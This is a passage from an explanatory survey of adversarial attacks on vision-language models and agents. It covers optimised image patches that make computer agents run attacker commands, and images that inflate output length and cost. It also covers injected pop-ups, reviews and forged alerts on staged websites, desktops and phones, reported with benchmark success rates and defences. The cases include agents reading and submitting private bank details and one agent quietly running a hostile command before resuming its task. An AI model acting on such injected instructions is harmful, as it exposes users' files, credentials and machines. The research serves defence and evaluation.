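A patch optimised for one request on one screen always worked in that situation. It often worked with other requests too, but never on another screen. The researchers then optimised patches on 12 requests and 12 screens together. The next table gives results for these patches at the lowest and highest temperatures the researchers tested. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely token.

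| Conditions not used in the optimisation | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| New requests and screens, different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Partway through a new task, on new social media screens | 42–67% | 38–45% |

For the last test, the agent opened a browser and found the social media site on its own, in one to ten steps. Its record of those steps became part of the model's input. The researchers then put the patch into the screenshot. The lower success rates suggest that the record interfered with the attack, though the attack still succeeded often.

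Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model's text exactly matched the target program. The agent's software would probably then have run the program, but the success rates do not measure how often the attack would have damaged the computer as intended.

### From model output to a changed computer

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, checked the computer itself. They tested agents built on five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and used each model's weights to optimise a separate patch for it. The patch appeared as an ordinary picture on two web pages the researchers controlled: a software project page and an imitation of a Chinese developers' site. Its colour values could differ from the original picture's by up to about 32 of 255 steps, four times the limit in the toy calculation.

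Each agent visited a page while doing a harmless task, such as writing a work log. The attacker had 15 goals, including copying a private key, changing a configuration file and stopping a VPN service. With two pages and four harmless tasks, this gave 120 cases for each model and 600 in all. The researchers ran each case once, in an isolated environment, and used three measures:

- T-ASR is the share of cases in which the model's output contains the attacker's full text.
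- TAPR is the share in which the agent's software recognises the output as the intended action, which is to open a terminal and enter a command.
- E2E-ASR is the share in which the final state of the computer shows the intended change, such as a copy of the private key in the attacker's folder.

TAPR is close to an attempt rate, and E2E-ASR is a completion rate. T-ASR is looser than both because it counts commands the model writes even if the agent doesn't act on them.

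| Model | T-ASR | TAPR | E2E-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The attacker's text appeared in 507 cases, the software recognised the action in 282, and the computer changed in 122. The software failed to recognise an action when agents surrounded the command with explanations, produced only fragments of it, or clicked somewhere on the screen instead of opening a terminal. Recognised actions failed to change the computer when agents typed the command into the wrong window, carried out steps in an unreliable order, or ran into restrictions on the computer.

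The first fall, from 84.5% to 47.0%, may also reflect a move from stored screenshots to a real browser, which can crop, compress or slightly shift the patch. This explanation applies only if T-ASR was measured offline. *AgentHijack* describes it as an offline measure in its method but lists the results as online.

Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 completed attacks, and without it the overall completion rate would be 11.5%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B seems the safest of the five models by effects, because it never completed an attack, but the most vulnerable by output, because it produced the attacker's text every time.

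These failures are little reassurance, because the agents had no special defence against the patches and most of the failures came from errors that also make agents fail at ordinary tasks, such as clicking in the wrong place. But larger models are not always more vulnerable. Qwen3.5-9B completed far fewer attacks than the smaller Qwen model.

The harmless tasks also favoured the attacker, since all four required the agent to open a terminal. The attack might succeed less often during a task such as comparing hotel prices, which gives the agent no reason to open one.

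In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, ran the attacker's command, and then went back to the software installation its user had requested. A user who checked only whether the installation had worked would not have noticed the attack.

### Position and image size

A patch that works on new screens may not work in new positions. Aichberger and colleagues moved the desktop icons and changed the surrounding posts, but kept the patch where it had been during optimisation. In *AgentHijack*, Liu and colleagues tested a patch in different positions. It produced the target text in 11 of 12 tests at its original coordinates, but failed in all 96 tests at eight nearby positions.

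Bailey and colleagues had shown that an attack image can still work when its position changes if the attacker prepares for this, but their movable square had to fill about half of the picture to make the model produce a fixed sentence reliably. This sensitivity to position is a serious practical obstacle for an attacker who places an advertisement on a web page, because the attacker usually cannot control the size of the visitor's window or how far the agent has scrolled.

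Resizing creates a similar problem, because it blends neighbouring pixels and can erase a finely tuned pattern. Aichberger and colleagues dealt with this by including an approximation of the agent's resizing step in the optimisation. Their patches therefore survived a resizing method known in advance, but might not survive an unfamiliar one. Some deployed products have a separate weakness, in which resizing reveals text that was invisible at full size.

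Compression and added noise also weaken many optimised images. In tests by Bailey and colleagues, images with larger pixel changes withstood noise better, and movable squares withstood both noise and strong compression. During optimisation, these squares had developed recognisable shapes, such as letters and objects, which noise and compression do not easily destroy. The researchers had not optimised any of the images to survive noise or compression, so an adaptive attack could withstand them better.

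Optimised images are less affected by new wording than by new positions. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports that its images, with pixel changes of at most 8/255, still worked with rephrased prompts on newer open models, including Qwen3-VL. The images were meant to affect the conversation only when the user reached a chosen topic, so the attack counted as successful only if the attacker's message appeared on that topic and not in earlier replies.

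### From open models to closed ones

An attacker who doesn't have a commercial model's weights can only optimise an image on open models and hope that it also works on the commercial one. Fu and colleagues thought in 2023 that this might work, since other attacks had already transferred to closed models, but they left testing it to future work. Later results have been mostly negative.

Bailey and colleagues found that images optimised on LLaVA did not work on BLIP-2, another open model, or vice versa. An image optimised on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. It did make the attacker's sentence somewhat more likely on BLIP-2, so they suggested that optimising on more models might help.

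Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch on three Llama 3.2 models, and it worked at least 90% of the time on each. It failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter base model, even though one of the three was the instruction-tuned version of that model.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested over 40 models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* and found it very hard to make jailbreak images that transferred broadly. They found partial transfer between models that started from the same weights and differed only in additional training. Images that trigger tool calls should be even harder to transfer, because a tool call requires an exact output and a jailbreak does not.

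*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for current products. It tested three transfer methods on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open models. In each task, the user asked an ordinary question about a scanned document, and the image was meant to make the model either reveal a personal detail from its instructions or issue an exact tool call. There were 100 tasks for each goal.

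| Method | What it optimises on | Personal details revealed | Exact tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE | Four versions of CLIP | 0% on every model | 0% on every model |
| CoTTA | Substitute models, matching the image's features to the attacker's instruction | At most 1% | At most 10% |
| TransferEns | Three small open vision-language models | 0% on every model | 0% on every model |

The 10% figure was for tool calls on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues built TransferEns to check whether the older methods failed because they work only at low resolution. It accepts larger images and sets no limit on the pixel changes, yet it did no better. Two of its three small models have larger relatives among the targets, so the images failed to transfer even within a model family.

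The papers that introduced ARE and CoTTA had both reported success against black-box models. The difference may come from the tasks as well as the models. It is easier to change a caption or a web agent's choice than to make a model write a complete tool call when the user has clearly asked for something else.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of possible outputs explains the poor transfer. An image classifier might choose among 1,000 labels, whereas a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10¹⁶⁵ different outputs of 33 tokens. This cannot be the full explanation, because optimised texts have transferred between language models, which have just as many possible outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues point instead to the connection between the image encoder and the language model. Each developer trains its own, so the same picture can reach two language models in quite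 different forms.

In the linear example, the attacker chose the direction of each pixel change to suit the first model's weights. If the signs of a second model's weights are unrelated to those of the first, the changes act like random noise and shift its score by about 0.012 instead of 4.7.

Commercial models' resistance to hostile images is specific to attacks that depend on finely adjusted pixels. In the same experiments, readable words on a picture succeeded far more often than any transferred image.

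Products that run an open model are much more exposed, because an attacker can download the same weights and optimise an image directly on them. A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the new weights private may gain only limited protection, since Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer of these images to models with additional training.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a very low success rate could matter, because if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a patch that worked one time in a million could compromise hundreds of computers. Chen and colleagues saw no successes in 100 tasks, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so it does not rule out such a low rate.

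## Images that make a model run longer and cost more

In an energy-latency attack, an image makes the model generate far more text than the user's question needs, which wastes time, electricity and money. This is easier than making the model write an exact tool call, because any long text works.

### Why length matters and who pays

The language model runs once for each token of an answer and stops when it produces its end token or reaches a limit the operator has set. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that time and energy both grow roughly linearly with the length of the answer.

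An attacker who submits one of these images to a service that charges per token mostly raises their own bill. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore identifies the main risk as services with free quotas, flat subscriptions or shared hardware, where the provider bears the extra cost.

The attacker can also get someone else to submit the image. *Hidden Tail* (2025) assumes that attackers spread such images on public platforms and that other people later give them to a model, using up their own quota or money. The attackers try to keep the model's answer plausible so that these users don't become suspicious.

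Other users may have to wait as well. Ni and colleagues ran four copies of a model behind a shared queue, with ordinary requests taking up 80% of the capacity. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an attack request took 5.2 times as long as an ordinary one. If ordinary requests use a fraction u of the capacity and each attack request takes k times as long, the queue is full when the number of attack requests per ordinary request reaches

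(1 − u) / (u × k) = 0.2 / (0.8 × 5.2) ≈ 0.048.

That is about 4.6% of all requests. In the experiment, the queue became overloaded when attacks made up 4% to 5% of requests.

### Verbose Images

Earlier attacks of this kind had targeted translation systems and small captioning models. Gao and colleagues designed theirs, called Verbose Images, for larger vision-language models. It is also the attack that fits the narrow sense of "exploitation". They used the models' weights to adjust pixels by at most 8 of 255 steps, with three aims:

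- **Delay the end token.** The attack lowers the average probability of the end token across all positions in the answer. In a simplified model where the chance of stopping is the same at every step, the expected length is 1 divided by that chance. Reducing it from 10% to 0.4% lengthens the average answer from 10 tokens to 250.
- **Raise uncertainty.** Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that keeps writing its usual caption will still tend to stop where that caption ends. The attack makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens more equal, which leads the model away from its usual wording.
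- **Increase diversity.** The attack pushes the model's internal vectors for the answer's tokens to point in more varied directions, which makes it harder for the model to settle on one coherent description.

Each aim works on its own, but combining all three produces the longest answers. On BLIP-2, answers averaged 119 tokens with the first aim alone, 140 with the second, 104 with the third and 227 with all three.

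The next table gives averages for 1,000 photographs from MS COCO, with answers limited to 512 tokens. Each cell shows the result for the original photographs, then for the altered ones.

| Model | Tokens | Seconds | Energy in joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 → 318.7 | 0.21 → 5.13 | 9.5 → 406.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 → 226.7 | 0.39 → 7.97 | 16.1 → 321.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 → 140.4 | 2.97 → 6.15 | 151.8 → 316.1 |
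| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 → 321.4 | 10.39 → 67.14 | 329.5 → 2,113.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a 7.87-fold increase in output length, compares the average across all four models before and after the attack. The increase for individual models ranged from 2.2 times for InstructBLIP to almost 32 times for BLIP. Much of that range comes from differences in how much the models normally write. BLIP's captions are normally ten tokens long, so they have far more room to grow before reaching 512 tokens.

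The altered images tended to produce either very long answers or short ones, which the averages don't show. Some of the short answers from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 were apologies for not being able to describe the image. The long answers were often visibly wrong. For BLIP, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture rose from 11% to 80%. A person reading such an answer would probably notice, but an automated pipeline might not.

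All four models are now old. When Ni and colleagues repeated the attack on newer ones, the average answer grew about threefold, from 80 to 252 words on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 86 to 233 on LLaVA-NeXT. Their own attack, which changes the user's prompt as well as the image, reached 441 and 369 words. The attacker has to control both, so it doesn't apply when a user finds the picture online and writes their own prompt.

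Making the image also takes a lot of energy. Gao and colleagues used about 67,000 joules to produce one for BLIP-2, and each time it was used, the victim spent about 305 joules more than on an ordinary image. The attacker would have to use it about 220 times before the victim's extra energy use matched the energy spent making it. However, a provider that stores answers to repeated requests can return the stored answer instead of running the model again.

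### Attacks without the model's weights

Evidence is mixed on whether these images transfer to other models. Gao and colleagues report that images made for BLIP lengthened MiniGPT-4's answers from 45 to 229 tokens, but some of their transfer results look wrong. In one, BLIP takes 10 seconds to write 49 tokens, although it wrote 319 tokens in 5 seconds in the main test. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested transferred Verbose Images on four models, including BLIP, and found that length changed by between −7% and +18%.

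Wang and colleagues queried the target model itself to find images that lengthen its answers. Their method sends many slightly different versions of a picture, estimates which changes lengthen the answer, and repeats the process. It made answers 47% to 128% longer, but it needs the probabilities of the output tokens, which many commercial services hide.

*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that uses only the length of the finished answer. The attack generates small patches, keeps those that produce the longest answers, and combines and varies them. It then makes the successful patches less conspicuous while checking that the answers stay long. On MS COCO, patches covering up to 5% of the picture increased response time by 47% on LLaVA-1.5, 48% on BLIP, 142% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 293% on InternVL3-8B.

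The researchers also tested three commercial services, with at most 500 queries to each:

| Model | Increase in answer length | Response time compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 2.25 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.4% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.6% | 2.29 times |

These increases are modest compared with those on the older open models, but hiding the weights and token probabilities does not prevent the attack. Response time grew more than response length, especially for Claude. Something other than the counted tokens, such as server load, may have contributed.

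Querying the target directly seems to make these attacks more effective. When Ni and colleagues sent Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview inputs made on open models, the median answer was only 1.07 times as long as normal. Direct search takes more effort on larger models. With 500 queries, Xing and colleagues pushed the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to its output limit for 92% of pictures, but the 32-billion-parameter version for only 36%.

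### Repetition, long reasoning and agents

Verbose Images tries to make the text more varied, but some later attacks try to make it repetitive. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) observed in *LingoLoop Attack* that models are more likely to stop after some kinds of word or punctuation than others, so their attack suppresses the end token most strongly at those points. It also shrinks the model's internal vectors, because the researchers found that small, uniform vectors go with repetitive text. A model caught in a loop continues until something outside it stops it. With the usual limits relaxed, the attack images made models produce up to 367 times as many tokens as ordinary images did.

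*Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another image attack that induces repetition. The attack increased response time more than 26-fold and raised GPU use and memory consumption by 20% each.

Attacks can also target models that reason at length before answering, by making the reasoning longer while the final answer stays short. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes such an attack on language models. For vision-language models, Xing and colleagues cite a 2026 attack in which text placed in a robot's surroundings triggers excessive reasoning. The delay could matter more than the added cost in that case, since a robot may have to act quickly.

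An agent can also run up costs through many short steps. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a malicious tool server leads an agent to call the same tool repeatedly and write long tool calls, while still completing the user's task. In an example from *OverServe* (2026), an agent makes 42 tool calls, 38 of them to check the status of a background process. The paper reports this as 8.4 times the normal number, which implies that five calls would have been enough. Both attacks use tools and text rather than images. An image that triggered repeated tool calls might have a similar effect, but these experiments do not test that.

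### Energy, time and token counts

Studies on open models generally report energy as well as length, including those by Gao, Bai and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Ni and colleagues; and Xing and colleagues. Most of the figures are software estimates for the graphics processor rather than meter readings for the whole machine. Ni and colleagues, for instance, read the processor's power at the end of each run, average the readings over repeated runs and multiply by the average response time. They say Verbose Images used the same kind of reading. Energy calculated this way rises almost automatically with response time, so it adds little independent evidence.

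The absolute energy figures also depend on the hardware. An ordinary caption from BLIP-2 took 16 joules in the original Verbose Images test and 67 in the test by Ni and colleagues, who used a different graphics processor. Multiples of normal energy use are therefore easier to compare than joules.

Outsiders cannot measure the energy a commercial service uses. For the three commercial models, Xing and colleagues report only token counts and how long a user waits. Ni and colleagues report only output length for their Gemini test.

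### What an output limit saves

Suppose a service pays $10 per million output tokens, a price chosen for illustration, and its normal answer has 300 tokens. An attacker causes 1,000 requests with an image that multiplies the length by m. With N requests, a price p per token, a normal length L and an output limit C, where C is at least L, the extra cost is

N × p × (min(m × L, C) − L).

The table shows the total cost of the 1,000 answers, leaving out the cost of reading the inputs:

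| Length multiplier | Tokens per answer without a limit | Cost without a limit | Cost with a 600-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 300 | $3 | $3 |
| 8 | 2,400 | $24 | $6 |
| 367 | 110,100 | $1,101 | $6 |

The limit reduces the extra cost from $21 to $3 in the first attack and from $1,098 to $3 in the second. An answer can cost at most C / L times the normal amount, or twice as much in this example, however strong the attack is.

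Experiments also show that limiting output length weakens these attacks. Ni and colleagues reran LingoLoop on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a limit of 512 tokens, and the average answer grew about sixfold, from 82 tokens to 502. The 367-fold increase came from tests with relaxed limits, including on a smaller version of the model. In the original Verbose Images study, lowering BLIP-2's limit from 1,024 tokens to 128 reduced the average attacked answer from 418 tokens to 62. Generating the attacked answer still used almost seven times as much energy as generating an ordinary caption, because even the lower limit is far above the eight tokens the model normally writes.

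Limiting the length of each answer does not limit the number of answers. An agent limited to 600 tokens per step can still generate 25,200 tokens in 42 steps. Agents therefore also need limits on the whole run, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists maximum numbers of turns, timeouts, retry limits and budgets. Chat services also need to limit how many requests each user can send.

### Users with long tasks

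Gao, Bai and colleagues argue that limiting output length is not feasible as a solution, because users need answers of very different lengths. In their example, MiniGPT-4 used 10 tokens to describe a picture in one sentence and 223 to describe it in detail. A 128-token limit would have cut off the detailed description. The problem is worse for someone who wants a transcript of a long contract. The missing part may contain the clause they need, and they may have to pay for a second request to get it.

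This is a good argument against using one low limit for every task, but not against limits in general. A developer can set a low limit for a product that only writes captions and a higher one for transcription, or let users approve a higher limit before a long job. The remaining risk is greatest in general-purpose assistants, where the operator can't tell in advance how long an answer should be, so an attacker can use the whole limit set for honest users.

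Stopping repetitive text would spare more of the long answers that people want, but it can also change ordinary answers and miss some attacks. Xing and colleagues tried penalising repeated words on 100 pairs of ordinary and attacked pictures for each of two models. The penalty shortened attacked answers by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3, but it also changed 94 of the 100 ordinary answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 on InternVL3. A rule that stopped generation when repetition became too frequent shortened attacked answers by only 27% and 36%, respectively. Attacks that produce varied text can largely avoid such rules. Early stopping reduced the cost of the attack by Ni and colleagues by less than 4% on average, because its answers rarely looped.

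### Evidence from deployed services

The attacks described here are researchers' own tests, not documented cases of outside attackers using such images against deployed products. The tests on commercial services come closest to real conditions, but the researchers submitted the images themselves and did not try to disrupt the services.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up agents' bills, cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in which language-model agents exceeded their budgets. Such overruns can come from programming errors that trap an agent in a loop as well as from attacks, so real attacks could be hard to recognise. A provider would see an unusually long answer to an ordinary question, and would need to examine the image or find a pattern across many requests to show that someone had caused it deliberately.

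## Agents attacked on staged websites, desktops and phones

An attacker can redirect an agent with ordinary text, without an optimised picture. Agents read the words on a screen, so a seller can type instructions into a product page and a stranger can send them by email. To measure how often this works without harming anyone, researchers build a copy of a website, desktop or phone app, give the agent an ordinary task, place hostile content where the agent will see it, and check what the agent does.

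The hostile content in most of these tests is readable text, a pop-up or a forged system alert. Any capable model can read it, so the attacker doesn't need the model's weights and can try the same message on many products. Optimised images, by contrast, seldom work on models other than those they were optimised for. People can read the message too, so the tests assume a user who hands over the task and stops watching. That user is innocent, whereas in other tests the user openly asks for the harm.

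### One attack on a copied shop

Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, built 306 tests around copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In some of the shopping tests, the attacker wants information from a private file, such as the user's bank details. A successful attack of this kind goes as follows:

1. The researchers start an isolated computer and save a file of invented bank details on it.
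2. They ask the agent to buy glasses at the cheapest price. The request does not mention files or bank accounts.
3. The agent opens the copied shop and takes a screenshot, which shows a pop-up among the products. The pop-up contains instructions to find the bank details and enter them in a form.
4. The model chooses its next action. It could close the pop-up and carry on shopping, but it treats the form as part of the purchase and writes a command to look for the file. The software runs the command and returns the result.
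5. The agent reads the file, types the details into the form and submits it. The page then sends the agent back to the shop, where it can continue looking for glasses.
6. Three language models read the log of the run, along with the user's task and the attacker's goal. Each decides whether the agent attempted the attack and whether it completed it, and the majority decides.

An agent that opens the file but never submits the form has attempted the attack without completing it. On 100 logs labelled by people, the majority vote matched the human labels for attempts in 98 cases and for completions in 95.

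Cao and colleagues also tested UI-TARS, a small model fine-tuned to operate screens. It attempted 79% of the attacks on the copy of Amazon and 70% of those on Messenger, but completed none. In one run, it opened a message that asked for bank account information and wrote that it should check its notes for the number, but then went on to the next message without looking for any notes. A later version of UI-TARS also completed none of the patch attacks in *AgentHijack*.

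### Results on five copied sites

The main experiment used computer agents, which could open local files and run commands, and browser agents, which worked only on the web and had access to a Google Drive account. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each agent attempted, then the percentage it completed, averaged over three runs. The table leaves out two of the six browser agents.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
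|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Computer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
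| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
| Browser, Llama 4 Maverick | 100 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |

The paper's abstract gives success rates of up to 51% for computer agents and 100% for browser agents, the highest on any one site.

Computer agents look safer than browser agents on the shopping, travel and news sites, but the two were tested under different conditions. Computer agents faced 219 attacks, and browser agents faced a different set of 87. The computer agents also ran on Anthropic's software, which includes its own protection against prompt injection. Browser agents could find the hostile text in the page's HTML as well as on the screen, so their results don't purely test vision. On Messenger, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did worse as a computer agent, completing 46.2% of attacks, compared with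 16.7% as a browser agent.

An attack is more likely to work when it resembles the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.7% of the email attacks when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but only 16.7% when the user wanted a summary. An instruction to send an email fits with the task of replying. Each rate is based on only ten attacks, but the gap is too large to be a sampling accident. The table's 56.7% for Gemini is the average of these two rates, so a different mix of tasks would have changed it.

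The same idea may explain why the computer agents did so well on the BBC site, where a pop-up about local files looked out of place in a news-summary task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack as suspicious in about two-thirds of cases there, but neither computer agent did so in more than 16% of cases on email.

Attacks also worked when the hostile message was last in the inbox rather than first. Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late messages and Sonnet 3.7 to early ones.

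### How an attack passes between an agent's parts

Some agents contain several models that send messages to one another, and an attack has to keep working through each exchange. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) traced this process in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, using VisualWebArena, a set of working copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-advertising site. They wrote 200 attacks in which a seller or forum user can change only their own text or a single picture. Some attacks aim to deceive the agent about a product's colour or price, while others aim to make it act, for example by putting the product in the cart. A program checks the site's final state or the agent's answer.

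When the attacker added text to a listing, an agent built on GPT-4o achieved the attacker's goal in 40% of tasks. The model received this text as text input, alongside the screenshot. The other attacks in the study used optimised pictures, including an early version of the transfer method that later failed on every current model in *Repeat-After-Me*. But the study's analysis of how influence spreads applies equally to readable messages.

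Suppose a captioner, a model that describes pictures in words, sends its captions to a policy model, which chooses the agent's actions. For any message c, let AdvIn(c) be 1 if a receiver that followed c perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 if it would not. The adversarial influence on a connection e is the average over many runs:

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)].

If 80% of captions carry the attack and the policy model follows half of those, λ is 0.8 before the policy model and 0.4 after it, which means the policy model blocked half of the attacks that reached it.

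In one experiment, Wu and colleagues optimised product pictures to fool an open-weight captioner. The attack's remaining influence, λ, fell from 0.92 after the captioner to 0.31 after GPT-4o, so about two-thirds of the hostile captions that reached GPT-4o had no effect. With the older GPT-4V as the policy model, the attack succeeded in 67% of tasks, the highest rate in the study.

Developers sometimes add another model to check the agent's work. Wu and colleagues tried two designs. In the first, an evaluator reviews a finished attempt and may send the agent back with written advice. In the second, a value function scores several proposed actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. Without a checker, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 31% of tasks. With one, success depended on which models received the hostile caption:

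| Models that receive the hostile caption | Success with an evaluator | Success with a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model only | 25% | 26% |
| Policy model and checker | 36% | 38% |
| Checker only | 8% | 8% |

A checker catches some of the hijacked actions when it works from information the attacker hasn't altered. If it reads the same hostile caption as the policy model, it approves more of them. An evaluator may also reject a correct attempt and give advice that leads the agent to the attacker's goal on the second try. A difference of five percentage points is only ten of the 200 tasks, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but both designs show the same pattern. An extra check is therefore most useful when the attacker's content cannot reach it.

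### Comments and reviews on a phone

Phone apps fill much of the screen with text from strangers, such as reviews, comments and profile descriptions. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested whether such text can redirect an agent that sees only the screen. (Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) also called their attack *MIRAGE*, but it uses optimised pictures in advertising spaces and requires the model's weights.)

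Guo and colleagues started with 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. Their software finds an area of the screen that an ordinary user could fill and writes a message that suits both the screen and the attacker's goal. An image-editing model then draws the message in the app's own style, and another model rejects images with obvious faults. In one example, the user wants to know what reviewers think of a product's battery life, and a planted review leads the agent to add the product to the cart.

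This produced 1,111 altered screenshots for eleven attack goals. An attack succeeded if the agent's next action was the one the attacker wanted.

| Model behind the agent | Attack success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.0% |

The choice of model mattered less than the app or the attacker's goal. The average success rate ranged from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon, a difference Guo and colleagues attribute to the amount of user-written content on display. Attacks meant to make the agent wait, swipe or open an external link were among the most successful, with rates of up to 88%. Those meant to make it grant a permission, follow an account or end the task early succeeded 17% to 26% of the time. Attacks were least successful at making the agent perform a back gesture, long-press or type the attacker's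 text.

Some of these goals are more harmful than others. An unnecessary wait may take a few seconds of the user's time, while granting a permission could expose private data. Each counts as one success in the overall rates.

The researchers also tested whether more realistic images fooled more agents. On a subset of 200 images, they found almost no correlation between realism and success (−0.03). A filter that removed only clumsy-looking posts would therefore do little to stop the most successful attacks.

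This result is weaker than it looks. A language model scored the realism, and its rankings agreed only loosely with those of human raters, who also disagreed among themselves. Such noise could hide a modest relationship. The software had also discarded many of the worst images before the test. The wording of the message did matter, since replacing the tailored messages with fixed templates cut the success rate by 12 percentage points on one model and 14 on another.

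Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the agents on matching unaltered screenshots, so an agent that tapped the wrong item may have made an ordinary mistake rather than followed the planted message. They chose user goals that left at least one user-written area as a plausible competing target, and they argue that this limits the problem. This choice could also make the problem worse, since agents are more likely to tap a plausible target by mistake.

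### Forged alerts and the 87.96% figure

Of these benchmarks, *MMA-SafetyBench*, by Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), covers the widest range of settings. It contains 1,083 altered trajectories (records of agents at work): 200 on websites, 209 on desktops, 283 on phones, 200 with documents and 191 with videos. Most of the hostile content is made to look authoritative, for example as a security check during a purchase, an urgent system error or an official stamp on a receipt. The table gives attack success rates for five of the nine models and the average for all nine.

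| Model | Web | Desktop | Phone | Document | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 51.5% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 42.6% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.5% | 73.7% | 32.5% | 21.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 22.0% | 14.4% | 30.4% | 28.0% | 40.8% |
| GLM-4.6V | 54.5% | 84.7% | 78.1% | 63.0% | 88.0% |
| Average of nine models | 43.0% | 63.7% | 51.2% | 48.9% | 69.2% |

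The 87.96% attack success rate in the abstract is the maximum, from GLM-4.6V on video. The average over all models and settings is 55.20%. In the video tests, the researchers put a forged alert in the last frame the model received. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer did what the attacker wanted, such as returning the attacker's link instead of answering the user's question.

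On websites, desktops and phones, an attack counts as successful if the model chooses a point inside the forged button. No software then clicks the button, so the results do not show whether any damage would have followed. In one desktop test, the user wanted to open a database of natural products, and a forged window displayed a request to approve unauthorised access. The model wrote that it would click the button to authorise access, but gave coordinates outside the button.

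Wang and colleagues record that attack as unsuccessful by the main measure. A second measure, the semantic compromise rate, counts cases where the model accepts the hostile instruction but misses the target, or abandons the user's task. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktops, the main measure was 42.6% and the second 79.0%. Some of this difference may come from ordinary failures, since the models' average success rate on the unaltered tasks was 84.0%.

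The original prompts also helped the attacker. Desktop agents were told to "trust on-screen prompts as necessary system steps", and phone agents were told to deal with urgent alerts immediately. When Wang and colleagues replaced these prompts, average attack success fell only to 50.6%. They call the new prompts neutral, but the one for websites and desktops warned agents not to give alerts and pop-ups priority over the user's instructions. The 50.6% success rate is stronger evidence of vulnerability than the 87.96% figure.

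The effect of the new prompts varied, and attack success against Llama on desktops rose from 14.4% to 35.9%. Llama also had the lowest success rate on unaltered tasks in four of the five settings, so its low attack rates are not evidence that it is especially safe. A different prompt, which told the models to put refusing malicious activity above all later instructions, lowered average attack success across the nine models to 19.5%.

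The tests are less varied than their number suggests. The 209 desktop attacks use 42 tasks, and the 191 video attacks come from 13 videos. GPT-5 judged all the results, including its own. Its scores matched human labels in 290 of 300 sampled cases, so large errors are unlikely. Most of the 10 disagreements were about whether a model had refused or partly complied.

### A simulation of spread between agents

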